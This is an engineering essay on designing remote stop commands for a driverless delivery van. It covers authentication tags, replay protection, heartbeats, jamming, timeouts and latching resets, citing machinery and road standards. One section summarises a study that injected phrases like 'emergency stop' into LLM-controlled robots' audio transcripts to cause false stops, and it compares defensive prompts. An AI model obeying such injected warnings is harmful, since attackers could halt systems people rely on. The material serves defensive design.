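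Each van should hold at least two keys, and each message should include a number identifying the key the server used. The operator can then replace one key at a time, keeping the old one valid until a test with the new one succeeds. The spare should be stored separately so that a single memory fault doesn't destroy both. If both keys fail their tests, the van should end its trip at the nearest safe place, because a supervisor can no longer stop it reliably.

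Old keys still need replacing, as the Taiwanese railway found after 19 years without a change, but expiry dates should be enforced before the van leaves the depot. EuroRadio is a useful model because, according to UNISIG, its equipment checks a key's validity only before opening a connection, and a key that expires later doesn't interrupt a connection in use.

Counters can fail too. If the server crashes and its operator restores yesterday's backup, the server will reuse old numbers and the vans will reject every command as a replay. A simple fix is to skip a million numbers ahead after every restoration. Each van must also keep the last accepted number in memory that survives a power cut, or an attacker could replay old commands after a restart.

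A wrong clock is harder to handle because it can make the van reject valid commands or accept expired ones. If the van's clock is 30 seconds fast, a command valid for ten seconds always seems to have expired. If it is ten minutes slow, the van will accept a held-back command for ten extra minutes. An attacker who can falsify satellite signals may be able to shift the clock.

The van can check that a command is recent without relying on the time of day. It includes a new random number in the status message it sends every second, and the server copies the latest number into any command. The van accepts the command only if it issued that number within the last ten seconds by its own timer. A timer that runs 1% fast is off by only a tenth of a second over that period. EuroRadio similarly has the train and the control centre each contribute a random number when they connect. They use these numbers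 to derive a new key, so messages from an earlier connection fail the check.

If the van's status messages don't reach the server, the server has no recent number to copy and must go back to an expiry time. When a command then arrives with a valid tag and a new number but the wrong time, a faulty clock is more likely than an attack. An attacker would have to intercept a genuine stop to exploit the wrong time, and the whole fleet produces only about one a day. The van can reasonably treat such a command as "stop when safe", so that the ADS chooses where to stop.

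### Guessing a tag or stealing a login

An attacker without the key can guess tags at random. Because commands expire, the attacker must keep starting over with a new message, and earlier wrong guesses don't help. The average number of attempts needed is therefore the number of possible tags, which is 2³² (about 4.3 billion) for a 32-bit tag. The table is based on 1,000 guesses a second at each van. In the last column, the attacker tries all 1,000 vans at once and succeeds by stopping any one of them.

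| Tag length | Average time to stop one chosen van | Average time to stop any van in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 4.7 hours | 17 seconds |
| 32 bits | 50 days | 72 minutes |
| 64 bits | 585 million years | 585,000 years |

Given the fleet figures, a 32-bit tag is too short for a command that arrives over a public network. Short tags are tempting inside a vehicle because a message on a classic CAN bus, the most common in-vehicle bus, carries at most eight bytes of data, which a 64-bit tag would fill.

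With a 64-bit tag, the gateway doesn't need to block further attempts after a few wrong guesses. Such a limit would let an attacker block the supervisor by sending wrong guesses. The gateway can instead check every message and alert the operator to failures. The operator would notice 1,000 failures a second long before a guess succeeded.

A long tag protects against guessing but not against weaknesses in the algorithm that produces it. EuroRadio's tag is 64 bits long but relies on DES, a cipher from the 1970s. Chothia and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees two messages with the same tag under the same key can find part of that key by trying every possibility. The attacker can then forge a permission to move, using optional fields in the message to make the tag match. Such repeated tags are rare, and the researchers estimated that an attacker would have to monitor every control centre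 in a country as large as the United Kingdom for 45 days to have a 1% chance of controlling a train. They saw no immediate danger, because trains exchange little data in short sessions. A new design should still use a current algorithm, since it has no need to accept even this small risk.

Stealing a supervisor's login avoids all of these numbers. The thief presses "stop", and the server attaches a perfect tag to the command. A longer tag or a better cipher makes no difference, so once the tag is long enough, further effort should go into the accounts. A physical security key at login makes a stolen password much less useful. The operator can also limit what each login can do:

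- A supervisor can stop only the vans assigned to them on that shift.
- An engineer who finds a software fault can order "stop when safe" but not "stop now".
- The manufacturer has to ask the operator for a stop, and has no command of its own.
- Police and fire services call the control room, where a supervisor looks at the camera picture and sends the command.

Each restriction can prevent a necessary stop. If the assigned supervisor is away from the desk, a colleague who sees the danger must be able to take over the van with one action. The server can allow this at once and alert a second person afterwards, which discourages misuse without delaying the stop. Giving police officers their own logins would save the time of a phone call, but it would add thousands of accounts that someone could steal.

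### When a stop command fails the check

Even a well-maintained system will sometimes reject a genuine command. Whether the van should obey a command with an invalid tag depends on how likely the command is to be genuine, and on how harmful it would be to obey a fake one or ignore a genuine one.

Let p be the probability that the command is genuine. If the van obeys, it makes a mistake only when the command is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it ignores the command, the expected cost is p × C_missed. Obeying is better when

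(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

The following ratios are invented, but they show how much a van's surroundings affect how sure it must be that a stop command is genuine. On a quiet side street, a missed stop might do 200 times as much harm as a false one, so the van should obey if the chance that the command is genuine exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. With a car close behind, a missed stop might be only four times as harmful, which raises the threshold to 20%. On a level crossing, the two mistakes might be equally harmful, which raises it to 50%.

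Estimating p is harder. Suppose the check wrongly rejects one in 1,000 genuine stops. The fleet needs one genuine stop a day, so this happens about once in 1,000 days. Suppose software errors and misdirected tests produce another nine rejected stop messages over the same period. One in ten rejected messages is then genuine, so p is 10% and the van should obey on the side street.

An attacker can overturn this estimate by sending forged commands. In the first nine months of 2023, Poland had about two forged stop signals a day. At that rate, the fleet would receive 2,000 forgeries in 1,000 days, and p would fall to about 0.05%, well below even the side-street threshold. With a ratio of 200, obeying rejected commands is the better policy only while there are fewer than 200 false commands for every genuine one, or about one false command every five days. If the attacker waits until a car is close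 behind the van, the ratio drops to four, and four forgeries in 1,000 days are enough to make obedience the wrong policy.

Past records don't solve this problem, because the number of forgeries depends on how the van responds to them. A fleet that ignores unauthenticated commands may receive no forgeries for years. If the operator concludes that forgeries are rare and lets the vans obey unauthenticated commands, attackers have a reason to forge them. The formula is reliable for random faults, where nobody reacts to the designer's choice. For attacks, the designer should assume that the attacker knows the rule and will exploit it at the worst place on the route. On that assumption, the van should not brake to a standstill for a command with an invalid tag.

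### Slowing down, looking for evidence or asking

The van can also slow down instead of stopping or ignoring the command. Slowing from 50 to 20 km/h at 1.71 m/s² takes about five seconds and 47 m, and a driver behind who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs a gap of only about 4 m. From 20 km/h, the van can stop within 4.5 m at 3.41 m/s², compared with 28 m from 50 km/h. A forged message would cause a short delay and a smaller risk of collision than a full stop would, and it would not strand the van on a crossing. However, slowing down doesn't help someone who is already under the van.

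While it slows, the van can check its sensors for evidence of danger. A knock detected by its collision sensor or a slipping wheel would make a rejected stop command much more credible. The absence of such evidence proves little, because the remote stop exists for dangers that the van's sensors have missed. An attacker can also fake evidence outside the van, for example by putting a dummy at the roadside to support a false command.

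Asking the operator is the most informative response because the server records every command. The van can send back the rejected command's number, and the server can automatically report within about a second whether it issued that command. In that time, the van slows only from 50 to about 44 km/h. If a supervisor has to read the question and reply, the answer takes four seconds, and the van slows to about 25 km/h.

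The reply needs proof as well. If the van rejected the command because its key is damaged, it will reject a reply made with the same key, so the server has to answer with the spare key. If an attacker jams the link and prevents any reply, the van must fall back on a fixed rule, such as driving at 20 km/h for ten seconds before resuming its normal speed.

The table sets out one possible set of rules for the stop controller.

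| Result of the check | Response |
|---|---|
| Everything correct | Carry out the command at once |
| Valid tag and new number, wrong time | Treat the command as "stop when safe" and alert the operator |
| Valid tag, number already used | Ignore the command and report a replay |
| Invalid tag, no other sign of danger | Slow to 20 km/h for up to ten seconds and ask the server |
| Invalid tag, and the van's own sensors suggest a collision | Stop and stay still |
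| Further invalid tags within ten minutes | Keep driving normally, alert the operator and go on checking every message |

The last rule stops an attacker from holding the van at 20 km/h all day. Its drawback is that a genuine command with a damaged tag might arrive during those ten minutes. The whole fleet receives one such command in 1,000 days, so this is very unlikely unless the attack itself damaged the tag.

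### Asking a language model to judge

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could judge an unverified warning from its content and the surroundings, as a person would. In the simulation, a household robot received a task, a picture of a room and a transcript of what its microphone had picked up. The model then chose an action, such as fetching an object or stopping. The attacker could only add short safety phrases to the transcript, such as "emergency stop" or "thermal runaway detected in motor".

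The researchers tested four models with seven instructions. The undefended baseline was an instruction to trust the audio. The other six were defenses, such as accepting only registered voices, comparing the warning with the picture, or treating all audio as unreliable.

With the five most effective phrases, the share of attacks that stopped the robot ranged from 0 to 94%, depending on the model and the instruction. Without a defensive instruction, the average was 68%. Requiring at least three signals within five seconds reduced it to 9%, and distrusting all audio reduced it to 12%. Accepting only registered voices reduced it only to 58%, because the models received just the words in a transcript and could not recognise voices. Two of the four models stopped the robot more often with this instruction than without it.

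When instructed to distrust all audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. Steinberg and Gal report that every instruction that reduced false stops also reduced responses to genuine warnings. On one model, the instruction to distrust audio also replaced most of the stops with a different kind of interruption. The robot stopped in only 10% of attacks, but in 88% it acknowledged the warning and did not continue its task.

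The models were also poor at judging whether several warnings supported each other. On one model, a single phrase stopped the robot 74% of the time and three different phrases stopped it 98% of the time, while repeating the same phrase had much less effect. Separate warnings are stronger evidence when they come from separate sources, but these all came from one attacker. An attacker could stop the van the same way if it accepted two unverified messages as confirmation of each other.

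Steinberg and Gal simulated a household robot and tested only written instructions. They did not test measures outside the model, such as checking a voice before transcribing it. Newer models may weigh the evidence better, but no model can find out who sent a message if nothing in its input shows this. A genuine warning with no visible cause may be identical to a forged one. The van should therefore check tags with ordinary fixed software, and a language model should play no part in deciding whether a command is authentic.

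### Signals that cannot carry a proof

Some people have the authority to stop the van but no way to send it a tag. When a police officer at a junction raises a hand, for example, the van has to decide from a camera image whether to obey. It can't just ignore such signals. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA lists failing to follow police, first responders and crossing guards as driving behaviour likely to break traffic law or lead to a citation.

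In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall over how its robotaxis respond to people directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision involving a robotaxi that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 recalled vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, and describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

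Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what happens if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer and waves the vehicle through a red light. The answer should depend on what the signal tells the vehicle to do. Anyone can already stop the vehicle by stepping into the road, so an impostor gains very little by raising a hand. The vehicle can therefore obey a signal to stop from anyone, provided it has room to brake safely. It needs better evidence that the person has authority before it obeys a signal to go through a red light, because an impostor could use that signal to send it into crossing traffic, which would otherwise be difficult.

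A uniform is weak evidence, since anyone can buy a high-visibility jacket. A marked police car and other drivers obeying the same person are harder to fake. The van can also send its camera picture to its supervisor for a check. It is already standing still, so a few seconds' delay usually does little harm, although an officer clearing the way for an ambulance needs a faster answer. The supervisor also has to check where the officer is sending the van. Hogan points out that a diversion could lead a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive, and a diversion could similarly take the van outside its ODD.

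As the Waymo collision shows, the van must not only recognise the officer but also remember the signal when a bus passes between them. Waymo had a similar problem a year earlier, when some of its vehicles stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but set off again before the lights had gone out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the recall remedy.

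If the van loses sight of an officer who has told it to stop, it should wait until the officer waves it on or the supervisor has looked at the junction and confirmed that the way is clear.

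## Deciding what the vehicle does when the link goes silent

The van cannot check or obey a stop command that never arrives. It also cannot distinguish a dead spot or a jammed link from ordinary silence, because a supervisor who sees nothing wrong sends no commands either.

### Permission that expires

A heartbeat removes the ambiguity of a silent link. The operator station keeps sending short messages that permit the van to move, and each permission lapses after a fraction of a second. If the link breaks or the station crashes, the permissions stop arriving and the van stops, just as it would if someone pressed the stop button. A hard-wired button works the same way, with electric current as the permission.

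A badly designed heartbeat can hide a failure. If the receiver only checks that something is transmitting on the right frequency, any stray transmitter can prevent the stop. Restarting a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives is better, but it fails when the network delays messages. Suppose a congested network stores heartbeats for five seconds and then delivers them in order, ten a second. The van receives a steady stream of heartbeats with valid tags and rising numbers, each five seconds old. If the operator station crashes, the van travels another 69 m before the heartbeats stop arriving.

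A two-way exchange prevents this, and it can share the link that carries the other commands. One cycle might go as follows.

1. At 0 ms, the van's stop controller sends the number 7,301 and starts a 500 ms timer for it.
2. The number reaches the operator station at 40 ms. If the supervisor's program is running and nobody has pressed the stop button, the station replies "permission 7,301" with a message authentication code.
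3. The reply arrives at 80 ms. The controller checks the code and confirms that it sent this number less than 500 ms ago. The van may now keep moving until 500 ms, counted from when the controller sent the number.
4. At 100 ms, the controller sends 7,302. A reply to that number extends the permission to 600 ms.
5. If no more replies arrive, the permission lapses and the controller starts its response to a lost link.

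If a reply spends five seconds in the network, the timer for the number it carries has already run out, so the controller discards it. The van relies only on its own timer, as it does with the random numbers that show a stop command is recent. The van also has to authenticate the numbers it sends, because otherwise an attacker could ask the station for permission 9,000 in advance, record the genuine reply and send it when the van reaches that number.

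The stop button should both send an explicit stop message and end the permissions. The message is faster. On a Wi-Fi link, for example, a round trip usually takes less than 10 ms, compared with a 500 ms timeout. If the message gets lost, the missing permissions still trigger a response when the timeout expires.

A heartbeat only proves that the program sending it is running. If the control server generates the permissions, it will keep sending them after the supervisor's screen has frozen, so the operator station should generate them instead.

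### A small robot with three layers

Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018), in *AutoRally*, describe a self-driving model truck that weighs 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h. It has three ways to stop:

- a relay that passes the throttle signal only while a good radio signal arrives from a handheld transmitter;
- a switch on the same transmitter that returns control to a human driver;
- a software message called "runstop" that disables autonomous driving.

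The relay acts as a hardware heartbeat, opening if the radio signal fails or the robot loses power. The relay and the switch use a separate radio link that bypasses the main computer, so they still work if the computer crashes.

A base station broadcasts the runstop message five times a second to every robot in range, so one button can stop them all. The robot's software acts on the latest message from each source, and Goldfain and colleagues do not say whether messages expire. If they don't, a robot that drove out of range would keep acting on the last "go" it received, and the operator would need the handheld transmitter to stop it.

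The team acknowledges that the robot has no true emergency stop, because equipment to cut power to its actuators would be too big and expensive and use too much power. The relay disconnects the throttle but does not apply the front brakes. Cutting only the throttle may be tolerable for a model truck on a test track, but a three-tonne van also has to brake.

### Choosing the timeout

At 50 km/h, each extra half-second of timeout lets the van travel another 6.9 m before it responds, but a shorter timeout causes more false stops.

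Suppose the controller should receive ten replies a second, and the network loses 1% of them independently. The chance of losing three particular replies in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. With 36,000 replies an hour, tripping after three misses gives about 0.036 false stops per vehicle-hour, or about 360 a day for 1,000 vans that each drive ten hours a day. Tripping after five misses gives about one false stop in four weeks for the whole fleet, and the van travels only 2.8 m further.

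Real networks perform much worse than this because losses come in bursts. A bridge blocks the signal for a second, or the modem loses contact while it switches between cell towers. The last column of the table uses the same 1% average loss, but with a 50% chance that the reply after a lost one is also lost.

| Misses before the timer trips | Travel before the response at 50 km/h | Trips per day in the fleet, independent losses | Trips per day in the fleet, losses in bursts |
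|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (0.3 s) | 4.2 m | 360 | 450,000 |
| 5 (0.5 s) | 6.9 m | 0.04 | 110,000 |
| 10 (1 s) | 13.9 m | Practically none | 3,500 |
| 20 (2 s) | 27.8 m | Practically none | 3 |

Each van loses 360 replies an hour in bursts averaging two replies, which makes 180 bursts an hour. One in four bursts reaches three misses, giving 45 trips an hour per van, and one in sixteen reaches five.

The 50% figure is invented, but it shows why the average loss rate is a poor basis for choosing a timeout. The operator needs to measure how long the gaps last on the actual routes. Sending heartbeats more often doesn't help, because it doesn't shorten the gaps. A second mobile network helps, but less than it would if the two networks failed independently, since the same bridge can block both.

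### Jamming as a stop command

If the van brakes to a stop whenever its permission to drive lapses, anyone who can jam the link for half a second can stop it. Authentication doesn't help, because jamming involves no forged message to reject. One jammer may also stop every van in range at once.

A jammer can halt a vehicle that stops when the link goes silent, or keep the supervisor from stopping one that ignores the silence. No timeout prevents both attacks. The designer can only decide how far the vehicle may travel without permission and what it does over that distance. Those choices depend mainly on whether anything on board can drive.

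### Machines on closed sites

A machine on a closed site can usually stop at once. At 10 km/h, a half-second timeout adds only 1.4 m to the stopping distance, and there is rarely a car close behind.

Machinery standards require a machine to stop when it loses its control signal. IEC 60204-1 (IEC, 2016) covers cableless control in clause 9.2.4 and lists IEC 62745 as the related standard. A member of the team that maintains IEC 60204-1 explains in Hoist Magazine that a cableless control station must have a separate, clearly identifiable means of stopping the machine. IEC 62745 adds an automatic stop if the receiver detects no valid signal within a set period. The period must come from a risk assessment and "should not exceed 0,5 s". When the signal returns, the machine must not start hazardous movement until someone takes a deliberate action.

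FME (2024), a Dutch industry association, presents the half-second as a firm limit, but in IEC 62745 it is a recommendation, worded with "should". FME also says that the machine may make a controlled stop instead of an emergency stop to avoid a hazardous situation, and that the control must clearly show whether the connection is active. The van could follow these rules in its depot.

### Vehicles with a remote driver

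A remotely driven vehicle has no driver once the link drops. Brettin and colleagues point out that driver-assistance features can't take over. Automatic emergency braking reacts only to imminent collisions, and lane-keeping and cruise control need a human to supervise them. The vehicle therefore has to begin stopping almost immediately, despite the risk of being hit from behind. SAE's J3016 offers little guidance. It leaves the loss of a remote driver's link to a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in the lane, but does not cover such strategies (Brettin and colleagues discuss this omission).

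Germany's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) requires a remotely driven vehicle to detect the loss of any data connection needed for remote driving. The vehicle must then be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other road users. The rules apply from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030 and limit remotely driven vehicles to 80 km/h.

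The onboard fallback may be less automated than the systems German law classes as highly or fully automated. This seems to allow the kind of assistance features that Brettin and colleagues consider unsuitable, although a manufacturer would still have to show that those features can stop the vehicle without endangering anyone.

Unauthorised access to the radio link must also trigger the minimal risk condition, but the regulation does not define such access. If it included forged messages that the vehicle rejects, an attacker could stop the vehicle by sending a message with an invalid authentication tag. A designer should ask the approval authority whether the rule covers only successful intrusions.

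The German rules also require the vehicle to slow down when the link deteriorates. They allow a combined delay of 0.2 seconds from camera to screen and from the controls to the vehicle's actuators. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers 2.8 m in that time. If the total delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the station must display a reduced speed of 40 km/h, which keeps the distance at 2.8 m. If the delay persists, the station repeats the calculation from the new speed, giving 32 km/h and then about 26. The remote driver must slow down as traffic allows. If the link fails gradually, the vehicle is therefore moving slowly by the time the link goes silent, but a jammer can cut a good link without warning.

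The station must also monitor the driver. If nobody is in the seat, the vehicle goes to a minimal risk condition. If the driver stops paying attention, the station gives a warning first. An ordinary heartbeat would miss a driver who has fallen asleep while the equipment still works.

British policy leaves more to the developer, who would have to choose a timeout and justify it in the safety case that the Law Commission recommends. Brettin and colleagues cite BSI Flex 1886, a British document on remote operation, as a sign that reliance on the connection is still an open research question.

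### The van with a working ADS

The delivery van can keep driving without the link, because its ADS is on board. What it loses is supervision, including the remote stop. It can reasonably continue for a limited time, at lower speed, while it looks for a safe place to stop. One possible schedule is:

- After 0.5 seconds without permission, the van tries its second network and keeps driving normally.
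- After 5 seconds, it slows to 30 km/h at 1.71 m/s², which reduces its later braking distance at 3.41 m/s² from 28 m to 10 m.
- After 30 seconds, it acts as if the supervisor had sent "stop when safe" and comes to rest within another 150 m.

At 50 km/h, the van travels 69 m in the first five seconds of silence, enough to pass under a bridge without slowing down. The separate stop controller should run the timers and brake if the ADS breaks the schedule, since a compromised ADS could report permissions that never arrived. The ADS should prefer a stopping place with good reception, because a van in a dead spot can't receive the command to move on.

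The drawback is that someone who jams a genuine "stop now" can keep the van moving for about 50 seconds and 440 m, compared with 35 m if it braked at 3.41 m/s² after half a second. Without a jammer, such a delay would be rare. If the link were down for 0.1% of driving time and the fleet had one genuine stop a day, a stop would coincide with an outage about once in 1,000 days.

The schedule should therefore depend on how much the van needs the link at that moment. If the van has raised an alert, or the supervisor has seen it behave oddly, the station can mark its permissions "strict". When a strict permission lapses, the van immediately starts a controlled stop, subject to the usual exception for level crossings. The same applies when a remote operator is guiding the van outside its operational design domain, unless a dedicated onboard system can complete a safer manoeuvre. An attacker could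 provoke an alert with a dummy in the road and then jam the link, but strict permissions at least limit this attack to a few vans at a time.

### Why error detection does not stop an attacker

Industrial safety protocols often use the *black channel* method. The designer treats everything between the two safety controllers, including modems, servers and networks, as a channel that may lose, corrupt, delay, repeat or misdirect messages. The controllers detect these errors with checksums, sequence numbers, addresses and timers, so the designer doesn't have to certify the mobile network as safety equipment.

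IEC 62745 shows how strict the error detection has to be. It calculates the hourly rate of undetected errors as

Λ = R × ν × b,

where R is the probability that an error in one message goes undetected, ν is the number of safety messages per hour and b is the number of receivers. This rate must stay below 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the safety function. Suppose the van's stop function may fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The limit for Λ is then one in ten million per hour. With 36,000 permissions an hour and one receiver, R must be below about 3 in a trillion.

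That figure applies only to random errors. As with the North American train brakes, an attacker can compute the correct checksum. IEC 62745 defines a valid signal as one that passes the receiver's error checks and carries its address, and neither requires a secret. Forged permissions are especially dangerous on a heartbeat link because an attacker can jam the station, imitate its permissions and keep the van moving after the supervisor has pressed the stop button. Running numbers don't prevent this, because the attacker can read the next number and copy it into the forged reply. The permissions therefore need a message authentication code as well as protection against random errors.

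The draft second edition of the machinery standard, IEC 62745, adds a clause on cybersecurity and levels of protection against jamming and against recording and replaying messages. It keeps the same definition of a valid signal. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026, and publication is planned for June 2027.

### Testing the silence

The team should test on a closed track at 50 km/h, because a test with the van parked can show that a warning light comes on but not how far the van travels before it stops. The setup should include a computer between the operator station and the gateway that can manipulate the network traffic. An independent instrument should record the van's speed and position, because the van's own log could share the fault under test.

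Under strict permissions, the van should stop within about 4.6 seconds and 35 m of the start of its last permission, plus the time its brakes take to build pressure. The normal schedule allows about 50 seconds and 440 m. The team should repeat each test many times, starting at different points in the heartbeat cycle.

| Test | What the team does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Blocks traffic in both directions, then in each direction alone | The van stops within the limit every time. |
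| Delay | Holds every reply back for five seconds, then delivers ten a second | The van stops as if the link were cut, although replies keep arriving. |
| Reorder | Swaps neighbouring replies without delaying any past its 500 ms limit | The van keeps driving, and an older reply never shortens or extends the newest permission. |
| Replay | Cuts the link and plays back a minute of recorded replies | The van stops as if no replies were arriving. |
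| Frozen station | Freezes the supervisor's program but leaves the server and network running | The permissions end and the van stops within the limit. |

The delay test is the most likely to expose a bad design. A controller that restarts its timer whenever a reply arrives passes the cut test, but in the delay test it lets the van keep driving for as long as old replies arrive.

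## Deciding whether the stop latches and who can release it

Once the van has stopped, it should not move again while someone is still underneath it, but it should not stay stopped long after the danger has gone. Machinery designers chose long ago to make the stop latch, so that it holds until someone deliberately resets it. They assumed that this person would be standing next to the machine.

### The rule for machines

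An emergency-stop button locks in when someone presses it and stays there until someone twists or pulls it out. ISO required this latching in 1996, in the first edition of ISO 13850, and allowed a reset only by hand on the device itself. The standard did not allow the reset to restart the machine. If workers had pressed several buttons, someone had to reset all of them before the machine could run.

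The foreword to the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 lists manual reset and mechanical latching among the significant changes, although the 1996 text contains both. One difference is that the general clause blocking start commands until the stop function is "reset" was changed to say "manually reset". The current edition, from 2015, keeps the rule and adds that the reset must be an intentional human action. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide, quotes another clause from the current edition, which requires the machine's instructions to tell users to inspect the machine and look for the reason for the stop before they release the button.

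In a note in the 2015 edition, ISO says that the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up, so a fitter who reaches into a press should not rely on the button alone. IDEC suggests buttons that each worker can secure with a personal padlock, so that a colleague cannot reset the machine while someone is inside it. Anyone who crawls under the van needs similar protection, because a supervisor in another city could reset the latch. A switch on the vehicle should physically disconnect the motor, and the person underneath should keep its key.

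The requirements for the reset itself are in another standard, ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems. The umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers quotes the 2006 edition in DGUV's *Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015). A manual reset must:

- use a separate device that a person operates by hand;
- work only if all safety functions and safeguards are working;
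- be a deliberate action;
- not cause movement or a hazard by itself;
- allow the control system to accept a separate start command;
- take effect only when the person lets go of the button.

The same edition places the reset button outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. If part of the zone is hidden, it suggests two buttons. A worker presses one inside the zone, then walks out and presses the other within a limited time, so someone has to go in and look. The space under the van is also hidden, so this procedure is worth borrowing.

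Requiring the operator to release the reset button prevents a jammed or taped-down button from resetting every stop. DGUV compared controllers that react to the press with controllers that react to the release. While the machine is waiting for a reset, a short circuit can cause a false reset in the first type. A jammed button that springs free, or a wire that breaks, can cause one in the second. A brief pulse of electrical interference can cause one in either type. DGUV concluded that the choice matters less than whether the controller monitors how the signal changes and detects faults. PLCnext's manual *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* says the standard specifies reacting to the release. The fourth edition accepts either type if the controller monitors the change, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023).

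A software fault on a network can have the same effect as the taped-down button. If the server sends the van a status message ten times a second and a fault leaves the "reset" field set to "yes", the messages would cancel every later stop within a tenth of a second. The van should instead require a one-time reset command that names the stop it ends, such as "reset stop 58,213", and includes a random number that the van issued after it came to rest. Recorded resets, resets repeated by a stuck program and resets sent in advance would then have no effect.

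### Testing the reasons on a road

A stop should latch mainly because the person in danger may still be there. According to *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a machine should generally not leave its safe state until the event that triggered the stop is over. But if a worker can step behind the safety door, the door may close with the worker still inside, so someone may also have to confirm by manual reset that the area is empty. DGUV accepts that a machine may not need a manual reset if it can reliably detect people or if its design keeps them out.

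The same distinction applies on the road. When the van stops for a pedestrian on a crossing, its sensors can track the pedestrian to the pavement, and the van can then drive on without anyone releasing the stop. A pedestrian underneath the van can be hidden from its sensors, like the worker behind the door, as the Cruise dragging showed. The stop should latch whenever the van's own sensors cannot confirm that the danger has passed.

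Latching also prevents a flickering signal from starting the van. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in one image out of ten. If a single image without a detection were enough to release the brakes, the van would start towards the pedestrian after about a second on average. Requiring two seconds without a detection would almost eliminate the problem if the misses were independent, but it would not protect a person lying close to the bumper, whom the sensors miss in every image.

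For radio-controlled machines, IEC 62745 requires that after a lost connection returns, the receiver ignore commands that could cause hazardous movement until it has received a message showing all the controls at rest. Otherwise, a crane could lurch because its operator was still pushing the lever when the radio came back. The van could similarly move on an old "drive on" command waiting in a server queue, so the server should delete that command when the link fails.

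If the van's driving computer can end a stop, an intruder who controls that computer can end it too, so the separate stop controller should hold the latch. It should store the latch in memory that survives a power cut, because if a restart cleared the latch, anyone who could crash the controller could release the van.

Latching causes problems on the road that it rarely causes in a factory. A forged stop strands the van with nobody there to release it, and its position may become more dangerous while it waits. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the van blocks a lane beyond a bend, ten cars a minute approach it, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting it. The chance of a collision is 0.3% over three minutes and about 4% over the 40 minutes a technician needs to arrive. If moving the van to the kerb carries a 0.1% risk of hurting someone, moving it is safer than waiting more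 than a minute.

A slow reset procedure also tempts staff to bypass it. DGUV reports that the fourth edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat safety functions. If every false stop delays the van by 40 minutes, supervisors will soon learn which box to tick so that it skips the inspection.

These costs are a reason to make some resets quick. They don't justify letting the van resume driving by itself after every stop, because a supervisor may have stopped it for a danger that its sensors cannot detect.

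### What the road rules require

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let a vehicle stopped in a minimal risk condition leave it only after a check confirms that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin quote the wording, which allows the confirmation to come from "self-checks of the ADS or/and" from an onboard or remote operator, so read literally, a vehicle could release itself.

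ISO 23793-1, the standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, is stricter and always requires a human to interact with the system before it resumes operation. The ISO rule is the better guide for a remote emergency stop. If the supervisor stopped the van because its ADS had failed to detect a cyclist, the same ADS will find nothing wrong and report that the cause has gone.

Under German rules, the vehicle proposes manoeuvres for leaving the stop, and the remote operator checks them and accepts one. If the vehicle asks for an alternative, the operator suggests one, and the vehicle carries it out if its automated driving system (ADS) accepts it. The operator may also have to deactivate the ADS. Under the Swiss rules, as Kröger and Brettin describe them, only a person on site may move a vehicle that cannot leave a minimal risk condition by itself.

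The German arrangement normally gives both sides a veto. This helps against a forged release because the vehicle can stay stopped if it detects someone in its path, but a faulty or compromised ADS can also keep it stopped for no good reason. The Swiss rule is harder to abuse over a network but means a longer wait.

The Machinery Regulation allows a remote supervisor to stop or start an autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless forklift, or bring it to a safe position. The supervisor may do so only while they can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The regulation treats moving a machine to safety as a separate action from starting it. Its section on protection against corruption also requires machinery to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions. For the van, that means recording every reset attempt, including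 rejected ones.

Kröger and Brettin examined the European, German, Swiss and American road rules and the main standards, and found no detailed specification for getting a vehicle from a minimal risk condition back into traffic or to a workshop. The rules also don't cover how to remove a vehicle if the cause of the stop persists, or what to do about a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply in a vehicle that can still drive.

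Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre in three groups. The vehicle may fail within its operational design domain, for example through an accident, a software error or a lost radio link. It may reach the limits of that domain, or it may face a situation its designers did not consider, such as misbehaviour by its occupants. The list mentions cyberattacks on traffic management systems, but no entry clearly covers a deliberate stop command from an operator, whether genuine or forged.

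They worked out what could happen next for five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. They built "scenario trees", which start from one cause and branch at yes-or-no questions until each branch reaches an end state. In most of the cases they examined, the vehicle could reach a minimal risk condition safely. Many branches then ended with the vehicle temporarily returning to the road, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, because staying put was riskier. In other cases, the vehicle would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond its design.

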